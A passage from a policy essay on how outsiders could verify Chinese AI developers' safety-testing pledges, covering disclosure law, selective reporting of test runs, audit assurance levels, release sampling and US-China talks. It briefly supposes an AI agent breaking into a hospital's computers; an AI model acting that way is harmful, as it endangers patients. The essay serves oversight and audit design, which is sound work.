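Unlike OpenAI, Chinese companies have to consider that a published test showing that a model can break into power stations might be used as evidence in an American sanctions case. AI Frontiers notes that in March 2025 the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, which restricts trade with American firms. It says a listing is sure to discourage even contacts that remain legal. The United States had added Zhipu to the list two months earlier.

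Staying silent protects a company less than it might expect, at least for open-weight models, because CAISI can download the model and publish the hacking score itself. Zhipu has also continued to answer the Future of Life Institute's questions since its listing. The information most likely to cause trouble with Washington is about chips and military customers, and neither is on the list. A company could redact any such information that ended up in a test report. Redaction wouldn't help a company whose test results alone made it a target, and delaying publication would only postpone the problem. By publishing, that company would take a real risk for the public's benefit, and its rivals might not do the same.

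Chinese law restricts some of these disclosures but not others. Rules from 2021 generally forbid publishing the details of a software flaw before a fix is available, and forbid giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A company that found new flaws while testing its model could publish the score immediately and the details later. The law on state secrets is less predictable because officials have wide discretion over what counts as a secret. A company that ran a test for a ministry might be unable to publish even a summary, or to explain why. In that case, outsiders should treat the company's promise as unverified.

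There is no sign of a general ban on publishing safety information. DeepSeek has published safety results in *Nature*, and Moonshot has published weapons-related tests. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024 and found strong agreement that users should have information about AI systems. One Chinese safety standard called for companies to disclose certain facts about their models.

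Those documents are more than two years old, and the rules are changing. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. A few days later, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reported Tang Jie's view that security comes from openness rather than barriers. Tang was discussing access to models, but his argument also makes it awkward for Zhipu to keep its test results private.

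If the new export controls covered technical details of advanced models, a company might need permission to publish parts of a system card. It could still publish the name of its safety lead, its whistleblowing policy and the history of its promises.

### The cost to small companies

Redaction and delay don't reduce the work involved. Most of that work is testing, which signatories of the Chinese pledge have already promised to do. Writing up a finished test takes only days, but even that would add noticeably to the workload of a start-up that releases dozens of models a year.

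Shorter entries would help. A company that releases one model in eight sizes could write a full card for the most capable version and a few lines for each of the others, saying what differs and which tests it repeated. Tse and colleagues similarly suggest the heaviest testing for models beyond the current frontier and much lighter checks for models well below it. SB 53 and the EU Code also have lighter requirements for smaller companies.

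A company's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its models are, though. A company with fifty employees can release a model that is as good at hacking as one from Alibaba, and attacks using it could do just as much harm. For the most capable models, small companies should get a shorter form and more time for the paperwork, but they should still have to run the tests.

### What a published record can't settle

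A company could fill in every row with true numbers and still mislead readers by leaving out failed tests. Suppose Lantern 4 actually gives usable help with 6% of malicious requests, just over its 5% limit. A test with 200 requests would still show a rate of 5% or less about a third of the time by chance. If Lantern ran the test five times with fresh requests, it would have about an 88% chance of passing at least once, and it could publish only that result.

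Records can also mislead unintentionally. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release and say that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August, at the start of the two-week delay, so it can only show what the company planned. Z.ai employees helped write the framework and may well have known that the evaluations were finished, but readers can't confirm this from the statement.

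Outright lies are riskier in detailed records, because an employee who knew that nobody had tested Lantern 4 in April could easily contradict the entry. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation by a large developer. For both reasons, detailed records should be more honest on average. But these deterrents work only if someone can find the lie, and the evidence is usually inside the company. Someone would need access to Lantern's internal records to find the four tests it left out.

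## What independent checkers would need to see

If Lantern ran its April test five times and published only a run it passed, the other four would probably still be in its computer logs. Each run involves 2,000 attempts to make the model misbehave (200 requests, ten tries each), and testing software normally records the time and the model version. A checker would have a good chance of finding the missing runs with access to the logs, but almost none with only the published entry.

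Outsiders can check some claims without this kind of access, such as a company's claim that it has published a safety framework. But they usually can't confirm when a company tested a model or whether it published every result.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more can't solve this problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose audits like those in finance, where an outsider reads private records and publishes a conclusion. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, so he has a stake in the idea.

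### Four levels of access

The table shows how far checkers could answer the five questions about a company's practice with each level of access. Each level includes those listed above it.

| Access | Rule | Staff and money | Every release | Effect | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Only if published | The company's own figures | Only releases with a published record | Partly, by retesting open weights | Only those the company announces |
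| Interviews and internal policies | Yes | Mostly | No, only what staff say usually happens | What staff remember | What staff remember |
| Test records and logs | Yes | Yes, including computing time | Yes, with a full list of releases | Yes, for recorded failures and repairs | Yes, if someone wrote them down |
| Models and staff before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a full list of releases | Yes, by repeating the tests | Yes, as they happen |

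Interviews require few resources and can reveal a lot. Suppose ByteDance's policy said that the head of its new safety department could stop a launch, and a checker asked five testers separately what happens when a model fails. If none of them had heard of this power, the rule would not be working. But staff may hide problems out of loyalty or fear of losing their jobs, and a company can coach them.

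Records are harder to fake convincingly. A real test on 10 April should have left a booking for computing time, a results file and probably some messages about what went wrong. Forging a consistent set of these would take some effort, and each extra person involved could later reveal the forgery.

For an open-weight model, these records matter more than early access, because outsiders can test the weights on launch day. Early access is more useful for closed models like Claude.

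Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence the audits justify. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between a company's documents and its practice |
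| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Sloppy testing and cherry-picked results | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

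An AAL-1 auditor tests several versions of a model but mostly takes the company's word for how it works. Such an audit could show that Alibaba's Qwen helps hackers, but not whether Alibaba had checked for this. AAL-2 is the lowest level that would do much to verify the Chinese pledge. At that level, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, reads its release checklists and confirms that the tested model is the one in use. The cost would be small for a company as well funded as Zhipu.

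In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

Even a careful audit can mislead if people apply its conclusion too widely. A company might have a well-tested flagship model and several riskier variants that the auditor never tested. It might also loosen a filter soon after the audit. An audit report should therefore specify the exact model and settings tested and list the changes that would make its conclusion out of date.

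### Choosing which releases to check

An auditor is unlikely to have time to read the test records for every release from a company like Alibaba, so they would check a random sample. Suppose a company with hundreds of releases skipped testing on a fifth of them. A sample of five releases would include none of the untested ones about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and a sample of ten would include none about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

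In general, if a share *s* of releases went untested, the chance that *n* random picks miss all of them is about (1 − *s*)^*n*:

| Share of releases untested | 5 picks | 10 picks | 20 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| One fifth | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| One half | 3% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

Sampling works better for companies with few releases, because each pick covers a larger share of them. If a company had 20 releases and skipped tests on four, a random sample of ten would miss all four about 4% of the time.

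An auditor who checks only a sample of releases can't confirm that a company kept its promise to test every one. If ten releases picked at random from a long list had all been tested, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the company had tested at least about three quarters of the releases on the list.

These figures assume that the auditor has a complete list of releases and chooses the sample. If the company chooses, it can hand over ten releases that it tested well. If it leaves untested releases off the list, even a random sample will miss them. For open-weight models, the auditor can compare the list with what the company has posted on download sites. For models used only internally, computing records would help, since a large model is hard to train or run without many chips.

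The company could also write a missing test record after hearing which releases the auditor had picked. To prevent this, the auditor could ask for a hash of every test record before choosing the sample. The company would then have to produce records that match the hashes. It could still forge records before handing over the hashes, but it would have to do so for all its untested releases, instead of just the one or two in the sample.

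The auditor should always check the most capable model and use the random sample for the rest. Otherwise, a sample of ten might contain only small translation models and miss the one release that could help someone attack a power station.

### What makes a checker independent

A checker is independent if it loses nothing by reporting unfavorable findings. Its independence depends on who pays it, who chooses it, who controls publication and what happens after it reports one.

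If MiniMax pays its auditor directly and can hire a different one next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. All the signatories could instead pay into a common fund, with someone outside the companies assigning the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and setting waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. From AAL-3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

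The company and the auditor should agree on the terms of publication before the audit starts. The company could have two weeks to correct factual errors and could redact trade secrets, but it shouldn't be able to remove the conclusion. If it withdraws partway through, the auditor should be free to say so. They should also agree on how to respond to a bad finding. For example, the company might have 30 days to fix the model and pay for a retest, after which the auditor would publish both results. If the auditor finds a serious danger, it would also need to be able to warn a regulator immediately.

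An auditor can badly fail the investors who rely on it, even if it is internationally respected and supervised by a regulator. In 2024, Chinese regulators fined PwC's mainland arm 441 million yuan and suspended it for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande, which had hugely overstated its revenue.

Reports on AI testing rarely contain enough information to judge whether the testers were independent. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a standard summary to each report. The summary would cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

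Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each of these nine points, using a scale of 0 to 2. The average was 0.86 overall, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. Only three reports got any credit on that last point, and all three were by Google or Cohere about their own models. METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, which test models built by others, scored zero on it in every report.

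DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 averaged 0.22, the same as Mistral's. Its V3 report got 0.56, the same as one of Google's. These scores measure how much the reports explain, not how good the tests were. The R1 score predates the safety details DeepSeek added for *Nature*.

### Who could do the checking

The candidates with the best access to Chinese companies tend to have the least credibility abroad. The ratings below are rough judgements.

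| Checker | Access to Chinese companies' records | Credibility in China | Credibility abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Probably the best, through AIIA | High | Low while its results are mostly anonymous |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Limited, because it develops rival models | High | Moderate, because it names the models it tests |
| Concordia AI | By invitation | Moderate | Fairly high |
| Foreign safety institutes | Almost none | Low, especially for CAISI | High in allied countries |
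| Commercial auditors | Good, if the company hires them | Fairly high | Depends on who pays and chooses |
| Joint or third-country body | None yet | Could be high | Could be high |

CAICT already gets companies to register for tests, so it could probably ask them for records. But it would be judging whether companies keep a pledge that it promotes. It could reduce this conflict of interest by letting someone else pick the sample and by publishing the results under the companies' names.

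Concordia AI calls its risk monitoring platform an effort to evaluate safety independently. It knows the Chinese companies well, and foreign researchers already work with it. But it has just written a risk framework with people from Z.ai, so it would be a poor choice as Z.ai's only auditor. METR has a similar problem in the United States. Brundage and colleagues count its review of an Anthropic risk report among the first real audits, but three of those colleagues work at METR.

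Commercial auditors may be the most practical option for checking records. Accountants and certification firms already have offices in China, and they know how to handle confidential files. Few of them can judge whether a test for biological weapons risks was any good, so they would need to hire specialists.

A body based in a third country, perhaps Singapore, could have both Chinese and American inspectors. It would need legal permission to see the records, and no government has offered that permission. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance. That might make a UN body easier for Beijing to accept, but probably harder for Washington.

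Several candidates could share the work. A commercial auditor could read Zhipu's records in Beijing while UK AISI tested the downloaded weights in London. If the auditor reported that the model had passed a hacking test and UK AISI found that it failed a similar one, both would have to explain the difference.

### What has begun in China and the United States

CAICT's plan for "testing and verification" is still the closest thing to an official programme for checking the Chinese pledge. CAICT would need to say whether it will look at companies' records or only test their models, as in its 2026 safety assessments.

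On 31 March 2026, at the first meeting of TC260's AI safety group, Shanghai AI Laboratory head Zhou Bowen called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, Concordia AI reports. The EU and the United States already recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but American officials first assessed how well each European inspectorate worked.

For AI, countries would have to agree on the questions, the number of attempts, the marking guide and the exact model file. They would also need to decide how far two scores can differ before someone investigates. CAISI's two slightly different hacking scores for GLM-5.2 suggest that small gaps are normal even when the tester is the same.

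Recognising individual tests would work better than recognising a general safety certificate, since part of a Chinese certificate might reflect political content rules. Recognition would also cover only a model's behaviour, not what the company did before release.

By the end of 2025, American companies had accepted more outside checking, but little of it would answer the harder questions. Besides METR's review for Anthropic, OpenAI had let outsiders review its safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and government institutes in the United States and Britain had tried deeper access to some models. But Brundage and colleagues concluded that full audits of the kind they propose did not yet exist. Most outside testers had the same access as ordinary customers. Participation was voluntary, contracts were usually confidential, and companies could influence the timing, the scope and what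 was published.

The Seoul Commitments are weak on this point too. Signatories agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check whether the companies follow their own frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the role of outside evaluators, but not to hire any.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

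The American and Chinese governments have started to discuss testing, but not inspections of each other's companies. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

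Accounts differ on when the talks began. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led a first session in September, with the next planned for 27 November. Yeni Şafak, citing the American administration, described the November session as the first.

The most relevant promise came on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods could lead to the common tests that mutual recognition would require, but it wouldn't let either side see a company's records.

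Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, where the Asia-Pacific summit took place on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Without a written text, an inspector would struggle to tell what counts as a breach.

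Outsiders might find the incident channel easier to check. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, the victims might notice, and their government would know whether it had received a warning. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

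An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreement would define an "incident" and who would answer on each side. Even a good channel for reporting incidents would mostly reveal failures after they happened, and it wouldn't show whether a company had tested its model.

### If neither country admits foreign inspectors

One objection to international checks is that neither Beijing nor Washington would let the other's inspectors into its leading AI companies. McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue alongside maximum pressure through export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

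Both governments have good reasons to refuse inspections. An inspector with access to weights could steal them, and test records may reveal how to attack a model. Trump has said he opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. Brundage and colleagues think verifying a US–China safety agreement might require AAL-4, so the tools may not be ready even if both governments were willing.

However, China has let American inspectors see sensitive corporate records before. Under a 2020 American law, Chinese companies faced removal from US stock exchanges if American inspectors couldn't check their auditors' work. In 2022, Chinese regulators agreed to allow the inspections. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that oversees auditors, spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading unredacted audit papers and interviewing staff. They chose eight audits to examine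 and found serious deficiencies in seven.

Those inspectors were looking at accounting, not at technology that both governments treat as a strategic asset, and the threat of delisting gave Washington a lot of leverage. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no American listing to lose. The arrangement is still a useful model because the Americans checked the auditors rather than the companies. Similarly, foreign inspectors could, without receiving any model weights, review how a Chinese auditor had examined Alibaba's test records.

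The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an international body, already inspects chemical plants in both China and the United States. Similar inspections of AI companies would miss more, because a copy of a model is much easier to hide than a chemical plant.

Checkers could still answer some of the five questions under narrower arrangements. Before every release, a company could deposit a hash of each test record with a notary in a third country, much as Lantern could with its limits. This would show that the record existed before the release, but not whether the test was any good or whether the company had invented the results.

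Foreign customers could ask for outside audits of safety testing. Cloud companies, including Alibaba Cloud, already hire outside accountants to check their security controls and give the reports to customers. In the more demanding type of report, the accountants examine a sample of records over several months to see whether staff followed the rules. A bank in Singapore could ask Alibaba to add a rule that no model is released without a completed safety test. The accountants would then sample releases as they already sample password changes, and no government would have to admit a foreign inspector. Because Alibaba would be paying the accountants, the bank should insist that they get a complete list of releases and sample from it at random.
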